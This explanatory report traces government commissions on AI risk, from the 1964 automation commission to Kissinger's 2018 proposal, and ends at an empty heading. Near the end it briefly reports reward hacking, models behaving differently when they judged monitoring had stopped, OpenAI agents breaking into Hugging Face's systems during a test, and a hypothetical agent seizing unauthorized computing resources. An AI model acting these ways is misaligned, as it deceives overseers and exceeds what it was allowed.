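# Government Commissions on AI Risk, from Kissinger's 2018 Proposal to the AI Safety Institutes

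## What a government commission does, and what "AI risk" covers

A government commission is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints to study a question and report on it. Several governments have used commissions to study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2018 Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, asked the US government to consider a presidential commission on AI. Since 2023 governments have also set up permanent institutes that test AI models and backed an international panel that assesses the research.

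Presidential and congressional commissions can only advise. A US president creates a presidential commission, usually by executive order. Congress creates a congressional commission by statute, and members of Congress choose some or all of the commissioners. Congress has created more than 170 congressional commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026).

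### How a commission differs from its neighbors

Some bodies called commissions are not commissions in the sense used here. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, is a regulator, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists it among the independent regulatory agencies. It licenses reactors and has no closing date. It can also order an operator to shut a reactor down, whereas the kind of commission this report covers could at most recommend the shutdown.

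A select committee consists of legislators. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Senate and House intelligence committees, both select committees, ran a joint inquiry. Congress then created a separate National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, known as the 9/11 Commission, which later became a model for American proposals on AI. In the statute that set it up, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003*, Congress barred serving officials from membership and required the commission to read the joint inquiry's findings first and go further only where they left a gap.

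A standing institute has a permanent staff and does its own research, as the National Institutes of Health do in medicine. The AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, are standing institutes. A scientific panel assesses research that others have published. One example is the US National Climate Assessment. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that its authors came from all 50 states and that it went through several rounds of public comment and agency review.

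### From the call to the uptake

Congress created the 9/11 Commission more than fourteen months after the attacks, under pressure from victims' relatives. Legislators can have good reasons to agree to a commission, such as when they lack expertise in a subject or when it falls under several committees, and both are true of AI. They can also have a less respectable one, "blame avoidance", which the Congressional Research Service lists among the standard criticisms of commissions. A legislator who votes for a commission can take credit for acting on a controversy without taking a side.

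The mandate is the list of questions that the body must answer. Congress gave the Antitrust Modernization Commission four broad duties. It gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created in 2009, a list of 22 possible causes to investigate. The deadline matters as much as the questions. *Designing Congressional Commissions* (Straus, 2022) points out that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices may take six months or more, yet one commission on college costs had less than six months to deliver its final report. If Congress sets a calendar date, every delay at the start shortens the time for study. Counting from the first meeting avoids this, but the report comes later. A commission with three years may produce careful advice on a question that has since changed.

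Members' conflicts of interest can disrupt a commission before it meets. In 2002, President George W. Bush picked Kissinger to chair the 9/11 Commission. Kissinger owned a consulting firm with international clients, and Democrats in Congress and spokesmen for the victims' families wanted him to disclose his finances. The White House replied that congressional disclosure rules did not bind an unsalaried presidential appointee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Capital insiders miscalculated*. Kissinger resigned on December 13, predicting in his letter to Bush that settling individual conflicts would only move the controversy to his firm (Fournier 2002, Associated Press). George Mitchell, a former Senate majority leader, withdrew the same week over his law firm's clients. Thomas Kean, a former governor of New Jersey, became chair. A commission on AI faces a similar difficulty, since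 many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies that sell it.

Congress had tried to balance that commission between the parties through its appointment rules. The president named the chairman, party leaders in the House and Senate named the other nine members, and no party could hold more than five of the ten seats.

The commission then gathers evidence. Nearly every congressional commission may hold hearings, and most may request information from federal agencies, but Congress seldom sets a penalty for agencies that ignore these requests. A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, is a stronger tool, but *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022) found only twelve commissions since 1989 that could issue one. Legislators worry that unelected commissioners might use subpoenas to stage a spectacle or hurt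 the other party, so they required the 9/11 Commission to have either the agreement of its chairman and vice chairman or six votes out of ten before issuing one. A court could punish refusal to comply as contempt.

The 9/11 Commission issued three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and the City of New York, and settled all three disputes without litigation. It reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed over 1,200 people. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which needed papers from private firms, issued subpoenas only after requests and public pressure had failed. The legal scholar Michael Perino, whose study Straus and Wolanin cite, concluded that this let firms stall until the commission ran out of time. The financial crisis inquiry is probably the closer parallel for AI, because companies hold much of the important evidence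 and have commercial reasons not to share it.

Commission members and staff need security clearances to read classified material, and Congress told agencies to process the 9/11 Commission's clearances quickly. Commissions can also borrow federal employees, known as detailees, who keep their rank and benefits at their home agency. This is a cheap way to get expertise, but it can put an agency's own employees in charge of investigating it. In 2005, Congress provided for a commission to investigate any future loss of a crewed spacecraft and barred it from borrowing NASA staff.

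A commission usually needs a simple majority to approve its report. Congress sometimes requires more. A commission on the future of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, could recommend only what 11 of its 17 members approved. A higher threshold may produce advice that both parties can support, but it may also lead commissioners who can't agree on specifics to settle for general statements. The 9/11 Commission reported unanimously without such a rule. When the evidence is secret, a commission can publish an unclassified version of its report and send a classified annex to the president and the congressional intelligence committees.

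Uptake comes last, and means the share of recommendations that governments adopt and how far they carry them out. Congress usually has no duty even to reply. The main exception is military base closures. Five times, Congress agreed in advance to consider a commission's list of closures under "fast track" procedures, which shielded members from the charge that they had failed to save the base in their own district. Rejected advice can still have some use. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, an astrophysicist who served on a NASA advisory committee, recalls in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) that the agency sometimes did not listen, but that members thought it important to get their view on the record.

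### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 out of concern that advisory groups had multiplied and that the public could not see what they did. The act generally covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or controls for advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. It would therefore normally cover a presidential commission of outside experts on AI.

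Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, set out what follows from that:

- The committee must file a charter, stating its mission and duties, before it can meet, and must file it again every two years.
- Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view on it.
- It must announce its meetings in advance and open them to the public, with some exceptions, and let people inspect its records.
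- A federal official must approve the agenda and attend every meeting.
- Federal officials, and never the committee, make the final decision.

Whether the Act covers a congressional commission depends largely on who appoints the members and who receives the report. Congress often decides this in the statute that creates the commission. It exempted the 9/11 Commission but still required it to hold public hearings where appropriate and to publish versions of its reports.

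The two-year rule makes it easy either to let a committee end or to keep it going. Ronald Reagan's order creating a committee on national security telecommunications set it to end in December 1982 unless someone extended it. Presidents kept extending it, most recently to September 2027, in the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

Two recent cases have tested the Act. In April 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers who disputed the scientific consensus on climate change and had them write a report in private, outside the FACA process. Two advocacy groups sued and won in January 2026, long after the report had become public. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. fired all 17 members of the government's main vaccine panel and chose replacements. In March 2026 a judge temporarily blocked the appointments, finding that the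 new panel was probably unbalanced, and Kennedy's department then rewrote the panel's charter. Courts can enforce the Act, but someone has to sue, and the ruling may come late.

The Act also does not protect a committee from closure. Scientific American reported that the same department closed 77 advisory committees in 2025, compared with two in fiscal year 2024. One of them, a fourteen-member committee on long COVID, had never met. The White House called the closed committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". A president cannot use an executive order to abolish a committee required by statute, which is one practical argument for asking Congress, rather than the president, to create a commission.

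### The kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" covers several different worries, and governments have assigned different ones to different bodies. Most of the definitions below draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations.

*Accidents* are unintended harms from systems that fail at their job. For example, a model might invent a fact, write faulty code or give bad medical advice. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, increase the danger because people have less chance to step in before the damage happens.

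*Misuse* means that a person uses a working system to do harm through fraud, fake intimate images, cyberattacks, or perhaps biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not yet cause this. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous ability.

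*Military instability* is the danger that AI makes war more likely or harder to stop. Automated warning and targeting systems could cut the time commanders have to decide from hours to minutes, and a state that fears a rival's lead in AI may rush weapons into service or strike first. The 2026 assessment has no section on this danger.

*Harm to work and public life* covers the effects of widespread AI use on society, even when each system works as its makers intended. Employers may need fewer workers, particularly those early in their careers. Cheap, persuasive machine-written text may distort public debate, and people who rely on AI may lose the habit of checking its answers.

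The kind of body that can study a risk depends largely on the risk. Economists can study AI's effect on jobs using public statistics and surveys. A commission on military instability needs members with security clearances. Studying loss of control requires access to the models, ideally before release, and few commissions have had the staff or legal power to get it.

### AI in 2018 and in late 2026

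When Kissinger made his proposal in June 2018, an AI system typically did one kind of task. Programs could label photographs, transcribe speech and translate passably, and AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go. OpenAI released its first GPT language model that month, but researchers had to train it further for each new task. No system could turn a plain English description into working software. By late 2025, when the evidence cited by Bengio and colleagues ends, a single system could do that, answer mathematical olympiad questions at gold-medal level, and reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. At least 700 million people used such systems every week. Now, in December 2026, the best models often complete software work that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, they have proved theorems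 that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and more than a billion people use them. The 9/11 Commission had eighteen months to study events that were already over. If a commission on AI had the same deadline, few people would still be using the models described in its first testimony by the time it reported.

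## Calls for official study before Kissinger, 1964 to early 2018

Kissinger complained in his June 2018 essay that the United States had not, as a nation, "systematically explored" AI. People had been asking governments for similar studies for decades. The earliest requests concerned automation, the use of machines to run a process with little human help.

### The automation commission, 1964 to 1966

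US unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed machines. The rate was still about 5.5% in March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The committee consisted of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). The three revolutions in the committee's name were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines.

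The committee spent most of the memorandum on cybernation. It argued that most people get their income from jobs, so if machines can produce almost without limit and need few workers, fewer people will earn the money to buy what the machines make. It doubted that the government could raise demand fast enough to put displaced workers back to work. As evidence, it noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1961 while unemployment stayed high, and it estimated that over eight million people wanted jobs, twice the official count. It concluded that every family should have an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked.

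Johnson appointed a commission on automation later that year, but the memorandum can't have been the cause, because he had asked Congress for the commission on March 9, thirteen days before the committee wrote to him (Johnson 1964, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*). An agency had commented on the idea in August 1963, according to the hearing record in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). Congress had also held nine days of hearings on automation beginning in October 1955, which Frazier (2025) describes in *Lessons From 1955*.

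Congress passed the statute in August 1964. The commission had to assess the pace of technological change, identify the jobs, industries and places that would suffer over the next ten years, find unmet needs that new technology could serve, and recommend laws. Johnson named all 14 members and the Senate confirmed them. The chairman was Howard Bowen, an economist who ran the University of Iowa. Other members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the head of the auto workers' union, Walter Reuther, and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM sold them. This dealt with the conflict of interest, but it meant that the member who probably knew most about computers took no position on the recommendations about them.

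The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress met for two days a month, heard many witnesses, and paid outside experts for studies, which fill 1,787 pages of appendices. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, came out in February 1966. The commission rejected the claim that productivity was about to make paid work obsolete, writing, "We dissent from this view."

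The commission had two main reasons. First, the pace of change had increased only modestly. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year before 1947 and by 3.2% a year after it, and without agriculture the later figure was only 2.5%. Second, new inventions spread slowly. A major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and another five to have a large effect on the economy. The commission therefore reasoned that nearly everything that would matter by 1976 was already visible in 1966, but a commission on AI could not safely use the same argument.

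The other reason was arithmetic. Unemployment falls only when total output grows faster than this sum:

growth of the labor force + growth of output per hour − the yearly fall in hours worked

Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1%, even though machines kept improving. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." It concluded that the number of people out of work depends on total demand, while technology helps determine which people lose their jobs.

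The commission rejected the alarm but still recommended much of what those raising it had asked for. It called for a minimum family income, government jobs for people no one else would hire, 14 years of free public education and a national computer system to match workers with vacancies. Five members, including Reuther, complained that the text lacked urgency. Two others thought it understated the benefits of technology.

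The sharpest criticism came that December in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer imagined a commission of horses in 1907, which would have seen horse employment and oats per horse rising for decades and recommended policies to keep demand growing. Cars and tractors replaced the horses, and no amount of government spending would have saved their jobs. The reviewer argued that machines might take over so much of production that income would flow to the people who owned them, and that the real commission had avoided this question to keep its members in agreement.

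The commission was mostly right about the decade it was asked to assess. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8% by the month it reported, according to Conversable Economist (2014), and later reached 3.4%. The Vietnam War was a large part of the reason, which fits the commission's theory well enough because war spending adds to demand. But over the longer term, many workers did worse. Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, cites a finding that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those who had not finished high school. Trade and technology both contributed. The commission had warned that progress might leave the poorly educated behind, but according to The American Interest, the public debate about automation was over by the time this happened on a large scale.

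Few of the commission's proposals were adopted. Bunk, a history website, describes them as "ultimately shelved". The commission wanted the federal government to run the employment service, but the states still run it. Congress funded public jobs under a 1973 law, then stopped in the early 1980s. Johnson appointed a second commission, on the income floor, in 1968. According to the *Heineman Commission Proposal*, the administration created it partly to postpone action until after the 1968 election. In November 1969 it proposed a negative income tax, under which the government pays families whose income falls below a set level. Congress never enacted a general income floor.

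Nobody had asked the automation commission to consider catastrophe. In 1965, while it was meeting, the British statistician I. J. Good published the argument that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. The White House did not directly address this idea, the "intelligence explosion", until 2016.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

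The automation commission also suggested a permanent body of private citizens to forecast social change and set out the alternatives. Philip Sporn, a commission member from the electric power industry, objected that this would let a "select elite" decide the nation's goals. The government did not create the body, but in 1972 Congress set up its own advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to do part of the same job.

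A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office. Congressional committees sent it questions, and its staff worked with outside experts, often for a year or more, to describe the probable effects of each policy option without recommending one. The office published about 750 studies. One from 1984 examined how computerized manufacturing would affect jobs and training, and another from 1985 included a case study of AI research.

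In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own budget, stopped funding the office. Its critics thought it worked too slowly and duplicated what other agencies did. The closure saved roughly $20 million a year, but Congress lost the only staff whose whole job was to explain new technology to legislators of both parties. The Congressional Research Service still wrote briefings, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, began a small trial of technology assessments in 2002. So when AI started to improve quickly in the 2010s, people who wanted Congress to have expert advice on it usually began by proposing a new body.

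### A federal robotics commission

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014, in Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. He began with Toyota, whose customers had complained that their cars accelerated on their own. Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The department's road safety agency lacked the expertise, so it borrowed engineers from NASA, who cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought the government could not keep borrowing NASA engineers each time a machine with complicated software hurt someone.

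Calo's commission would have been a standing agency with a handful of engineers alongside experts in law and policy. It would have funded basic research, filed briefs in court cases and advised other agencies on matters such as driverless cars, drones and trading algorithms. It would not have made rules, at least at first. Calo was interested in physical injury, privacy and whom to blame when a robot does something no one intended. He did not discuss superhuman AI or any other catastrophic risk. In a footnote, he regretted the loss of the Office of Technology Assessment and mentioned reviving it as an alternative.

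Calo expected people to ask whether the country needed another agency. He conceded that existing bodies, such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, could hold the expertise, but thought that spreading it across agencies would make less sense as robots became common. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) criticized him for leaving out several existing efforts, among them the National Robotics Initiative and two congressional caucuses. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* objected that advisory agencies tend to turn into regulators. Calo's paper partly supports this objection. He wrote that the country would want the "kernel" of an agency that could one day regulate robotics in earnest, and one of his precedents was the Federal Radio Commission, which grew into the Federal Communications Commission.

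Congress did not create the robotics commission.

### The 2015 open letter and the White House report of 2016

Concern about much more powerful AI reached a wide public in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter on AI research. More than 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers. The letter was mild because Max Tegmark of MIT, who circulated it, wanted a text that both worried and unworried researchers could sign. It called for research into making AI reliable and beneficial, and a twelve-page companion document listed the topics, including the possible loss of control over superintelligent machines. The signatories asked scientists to do this work and did not propose a government commission. Within days, Musk gave the institute $10 million for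 research grants.

The government began its own study in May 2016, when the Obama administration chartered a subcommittee on AI with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA. The White House science office held five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and asked for public comments, receiving 161. On October 12 the National Science and Technology Council published the findings in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covered regulation, jobs, bias in criminal justice, driverless cars, cybersecurity and weapons.

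They also spent about a page on long-term risk. The council described the intelligence explosion and the fear that humans might lose control or die out, but concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy," for two reasons. It said most experts in industry thought that general AI, a system as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. It also said the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified, namely fix the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on later ones.

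The forecast was less reliable than it sounded. The cover letter called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the council also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of it by 2040 at 50% or more. It would be odd for a technology to go from very unlikely to an even chance in four years.

The second argument is better. It holds if preparing for dangerous AI means doing research and fixing present faults, but it fails for precautions that take years to build and have little use until AI systems are powerful, such as a government staff that can test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Governments only started to build such precautions in 2023.

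The council did ask for an early warning system, recommending that the subcommittee track milestones in AI and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch progress abroad, and that companies tell the government when a milestone was near. It had asked researchers which events would suggest that general AI was approaching. Some suggested a single method that could do work that had previously required several. Others suggested transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. OpenAI's first GPT model, released the same month as Kissinger's essay, used transfer learning, and a few years later its successors were writing, translating and programming with one method. The council had also noted that monitoring would get harder if competition made companies more secretive.

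The workshop speakers mostly discussed the safety of ordinary machines. Several cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the workshop and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that may learn to switch off its own camera if its makers reward it for seeing no mess. This is a small version of the loss of control problem. The council quoted the example at length, though it had set aside the larger problem a few dozen pages earlier.

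The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, nevertheless called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the council had acknowledged the risk and recommended research on it.

The White House quickly carried out one of the council's recommendations, a study of AI and jobs by the end of the year. It published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) on December 20. A month later Donald Trump became president. In March 2017 his treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told the news site Axios that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar. The White House science office had no confirmed director for almost two years.

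### Proposals in Britain and the European Parliament

On the same day as the White House report, the Science and Technology Committee of the British House of Commons published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for data science. The commission was to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments" in AI, propose principles to govern its use and advise the government on any limits. Its members were to include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists, and people from industry, charities and the public. This remit was worded broadly enough to include long-term risk, but the committee was mainly concerned with bias, privacy, accountability and whether people could understand a machine's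 decisions.

The government replied in January 2017 and did not agree to create the commission. It pointed to a review of data governance that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already conducting. The academies finished in June 2017 and called for a new body to oversee how the country governs data. That November the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on data and AI. The Centre resembled the commission the committee had wanted, but it came a year later and focused on data ethics.

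In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution on the law of robotics. The resolution, on which Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg had led the work, asked the European Commission, the European Union's executive, to consider creating an agency for robotics and AI that would give public authorities technical, ethical and legal expertise. Most of the text concerned liability for damage, but a suggestion that the most advanced robots might one day have legal status as "electronic persons" received most of the publicity.

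Parliament removed most of the warning about long-term risk during the drafting. Delvaux's draft of May 2016 warned that AI might surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and that without preparation humanity might lose control of it, putting the survival of the species in doubt. The adopted text said only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The European Commission, which can decline such a request if it gives reasons, did not propose the agency and turned to an expert group in 2018.

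### Musk's appeal, a bill and an audit office

Speaking to US state governors in Rhode Island in July 2017, Musk called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization and said that regulators should act before a disaster, instead of after one as they usually did. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona and an opponent of regulation, asked how anyone could regulate something before knowing what it was. Musk replied that a new agency should first learn what AI companies were doing and make rules afterwards. He was calling for official study, but by a permanent regulator with power over companies rather than by a commission. Governors cannot create a federal agency, and no agency followed. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called such warnings "pretty irresponsible" when asked about them.

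That December, Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative John Delaney, both Democrats, introduced the first detailed bill in Congress, the FUTURE of AI Act, with Republican co-sponsors in each chamber. It would have required the secretary of commerce to set up an advisory committee of 19 voting members from universities, industry, civil society and labor unions. The committee would have had about 18 months to report on competitiveness, jobs, bias, privacy, legal responsibility and data sharing. The sponsors defined general AI in nearly the same words the White House had used in 2016, but did not make its dangers a topic of study. The bill died without a vote. Three years later, Congress ordered the commerce secretary to create a similar body, the National AI Advisory Committee.

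The GAO published its own technology assessment in March 2018, at the request of the House science committee. Gene Dodaro, the head of the GAO, had gathered experts from industry, government, universities and nonprofits for a two-day forum in July 2017, and his staff added interviews and a review of published research. The assessment covered AI in cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. These areas did not include weapons or catastrophic risk. The assessment also listed issues for policymakers to consider, such as how to encourage companies to share data and how to decide which risks are acceptable. In 2019 the GAO created a larger science and technology team, which took on more of the old Office of Technology Assessment's work.

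### Was Kissinger right?

The government had studied AI in an organized way before Kissinger's essay appeared, so he was wrong if he meant that it had not. The 2016 inquiry drew on most of the large federal departments, took evidence in public and led to a second study, on the economy, within ten weeks. The GAO finished its assessment less than three months before the essay.

But Kissinger had a case when he complained that the country had not explored AI's "full scope". In 2016 officials gave about a page to superintelligence and two to weapons, and the GAO's four areas included neither topic. Neither inquiry tested an AI system, and both relied on what experts chose to tell them. The 2016 officials' work also depended on the president they served, and the next administration had no duty to continue it. A commission created by statute would at least have outlasted the election. Representative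 Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill to create one, limited to national security, in March 2018.

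## Kissinger's 2018 proposal and the argument behind it

Kissinger was 94 and had no technical training when he wrote *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). He traced his interest in AI to a conference session he had almost skipped. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge the champions of the board game Go, and insisted that nobody could have programmed its skill in advance. The program started from the rules, played countless games against itself, and became better than the people who had built it. Kissinger wondered whether humanity might share the fate of the Incas, who could not understand the newly arrived Spanish.

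This description fits later programs better. The AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had first learned from a large collection of human games, and DeepMind didn't publish a version trained without them until 2017.

Kissinger probably heard the talk at the 2015 Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of European and American politicians and executives. He wrote in 2018 that it took place "three years ago", before AlphaGo had played the champions, and The Washington Times (2015) reported that he was at the June conference that year and that AI was on the agenda. TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* reports that Eric Schmidt of Google persuaded him to attend the talk, but dates it to the 2016 conference.

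Kissinger then organized private discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities. He told TIME that Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. In an earlier talk at Google, Schmidt's company, Kissinger had called it a threat to civilization because a single firm could supply the public's information and adjust it to whatever the public found plausible.

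### The argument of the essay

Kissinger began with the printing press, which had spread empirical knowledge, and reason gradually replaced religious doctrine as the way Europeans explained the world. The modern political order grew out of that change. He thought the internet was already undoing that order. In his account, people look up facts without working out what they mean, search engines tailor results to what each user seems to want, and politicians under pressure from many small groups have no time to reflect.

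Kissinger argued that AI would go further because it "establishes its own objectives", whereas automation finds better means to a goal that people have set. If so, people may come to depend on machines whose aims they did not choose and whose reasoning they cannot follow.

Kissinger's claim that AI sets its own objectives is the weakest step in his argument. AlphaGo's programmers gave it the objective of winning, and the program found only the moves. Kissinger partly admitted this later in the same essay, when he complained that a Go program has no purpose except winning. He eventually dropped the claim. In 2019 he and two co-authors wrote that AI has no independently developed goals, and in 2023 he treated machines that set their own objectives as something still to come.

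His practical worries survive without it, since a machine can do harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. He listed three.

*Unintended results.* Kissinger thought a machine was more likely to misread its makers' instructions, because it lacked context, than to turn on them. His example was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 to talk like a 19-year-old girl. Tay was soon producing racist and sexist messages, largely because users had fed it abuse. Kissinger acknowledged that some technologists blamed a badly designed experiment, but he asked whether small deviations of this kind could build up over time into "catastrophic departures".

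Kissinger worried that AI could change human thought and values. In his example, people had played Go partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life, and a machine that plays only to win changes the game's purpose. He also asked whether children should learn values by talking to algorithms. He doubted that programmers could solve the problem by requiring "ethical" outcomes, because philosophers have never agreed on what the word means.

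An AI system might reach a correct answer that neither it nor any person could explain. Kissinger asked who would be liable for such a system's mistakes, and what would happen to societies that could no longer interpret the world around them.

### One sentence about a commission

Kissinger thought no existing group would take up these questions. Scientists and companies wanted to advance the technology, philosophers did not know enough about it, and governments were more likely to study its uses in "security and intelligence" than its effect on the human condition. So he asked the US government to consider "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision".

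Kissinger said almost nothing else about the commission. He presumably wanted philosophers and historians among its members, since he hoped above all to relate AI to "humanistic traditions", but he named no people or professions. He did not say whether the commission could demand documents from companies, when it should report, or what the president should do with its advice. He also left unclear whether the "national vision" was meant to restrain AI or only guide it. He warned of catastrophe, yet proposed no limit on research and expected extraordinary benefits in medicine and clean energy. His only firm point about timing was that the country would find it had "started too late" if it did not begin soon.

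The prediction about governments came true within three months. In August 2018 the U.S. Congress created a commission on AI and told it to consider how to "advance the development" of the technology for national security. The Defense Department has since made agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several other companies to use their services in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

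### The reply in Scientific American

Timothy Carone, who taught in the business school at the University of Notre Dame, replied in July on Scientific American's blog network. In *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, Carone (2018) accused Kissinger of a "conflation error", by which he meant treating success at games as if it predicted success at everything else.

Carone called chess and Go "bounded". Their rules never change, so a hundred-year-old chess book is still useful, and a program can practice against itself as often as its makers like. He asked readers to imagine a version of chess that had different rules in Chicago on Tuesdays than in Moscow on Thursdays, and that let players change the pieces' roles mid-game. He thought business was like this because regulations, demand and technology keep changing. Nobody can list all the rules for judging an insurance claim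 or running a supply chain, even one for bubblegum. An AI system can learn such work only from huge amounts of data, and its owners may need a year or more to find out whether it does the work well.

He concluded that famous people were warning of existential threats when "none exist and there is no proof yet that they can exist". He worried that such warnings would put people off useful machines, such as self-driving cars. He did not mention the proposed commission or respond to Kissinger's concern about human thought.

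James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was also skeptical that year. He was not replying to Kissinger, but in CSIS's *Waiting for Skynet* he rejected the same kind of fear. He argued that people write algorithms and will decide how to use them. He cited the 1964 warning to President Johnson about cybernation as a false alarm, and noted that even those who thought AI was different expected no disaster for decades. In the meantime, he argued, the country should work on education, invest in research "for AI leadership" and share the new wealth.

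### The three concerns in 2026

Carone was right that winning at Go does not show that a program can process an insurance claim, and AlphaGo never learned to do so. But other AI systems learned open-ended work by a different route. Companies trained language models on enormous amounts of text, which is roughly the method Carone had described for unbounded problems. They then added reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind AlphaGo, on tasks such as mathematics and programming. By October 2024 one model could compare hotels and airfares and book a vacation, according to Schmidt in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (TIME, November 2025). The best models of late 2026 also finish long software projects. Carone had not claimed that this was impossible, but he had treated the gap between games and ordinary work as a reason not to worry, and much of that gap has closed.

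Kissinger was right that AI could produce unintended results and mostly wrong about the cause. He expected machines to fail because they did not understand what people meant, but current models usually understand instructions well. A newer problem comes from training, where a model rewarded for a high score may learn to raise the score without doing the work. Schmidt reports that researchers, including some at OpenAI, have seen reasoning models change their behavior when the models appeared to conclude that monitoring had stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. This problem is harder to fix than Tay's, because clearer instructions do not help if the model already understood the original ones.

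Schmidt also imagines a business owner who leaves an agent to improve a supply chain overnight and finds in the morning that it has taken far more of the company's computing resources than anyone authorized. The case is hypothetical, and Schmidt is hardly neutral, as Kissinger's co-author and an investor in Anthropic. But Carone had chosen the same kind of job to show why people should not be afraid. Nobody has yet seen small errors grow into the catastrophe Kissinger described, but Carone's claim that there was no proof such a threat could exist is much harder to defend now than it was in 2018.

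The concern about human thought is the hardest of the three to judge. Kissinger asked whether people could learn the moves that AlphaGo had discovered. They could, and professional Go players now train with such programs and have adopted some of their openings. His larger fear was that people would stop thinking for themselves, and the evidence on this is still limited. Children now ask chatbots about right and wrong, so the question is no longer speculative. Testing a model before its release can't answer it, so researchers would have to follow the people who use the models, probably for years.

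On unexplained decisions, Carone largely agreed with Kissinger. He wrote that it was "very difficult to interrogate the AI", and cited a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators could collect data from the self-driving car but could not ask it why it had failed to stop. (Carone wrote that it had hit another vehicle. In fact it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.)

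Models in 2026 can produce reasons for almost anything if a user asks. In mathematics this largely answers Kissinger's objection, because a proof is a complete justification and a computer can check every line of it. Medicine, hiring and war have no such check. A model's explanation of its decision may sound convincing but omit what produced the decision, and a user who believes a false explanation may be worse off than one who has none. Kissinger told TIME in 2021 that an AI system can arrive at a correct conclusion "but you don't know why", which is still true of most decisions outside mathematics.

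### What the White House had announced on May 10

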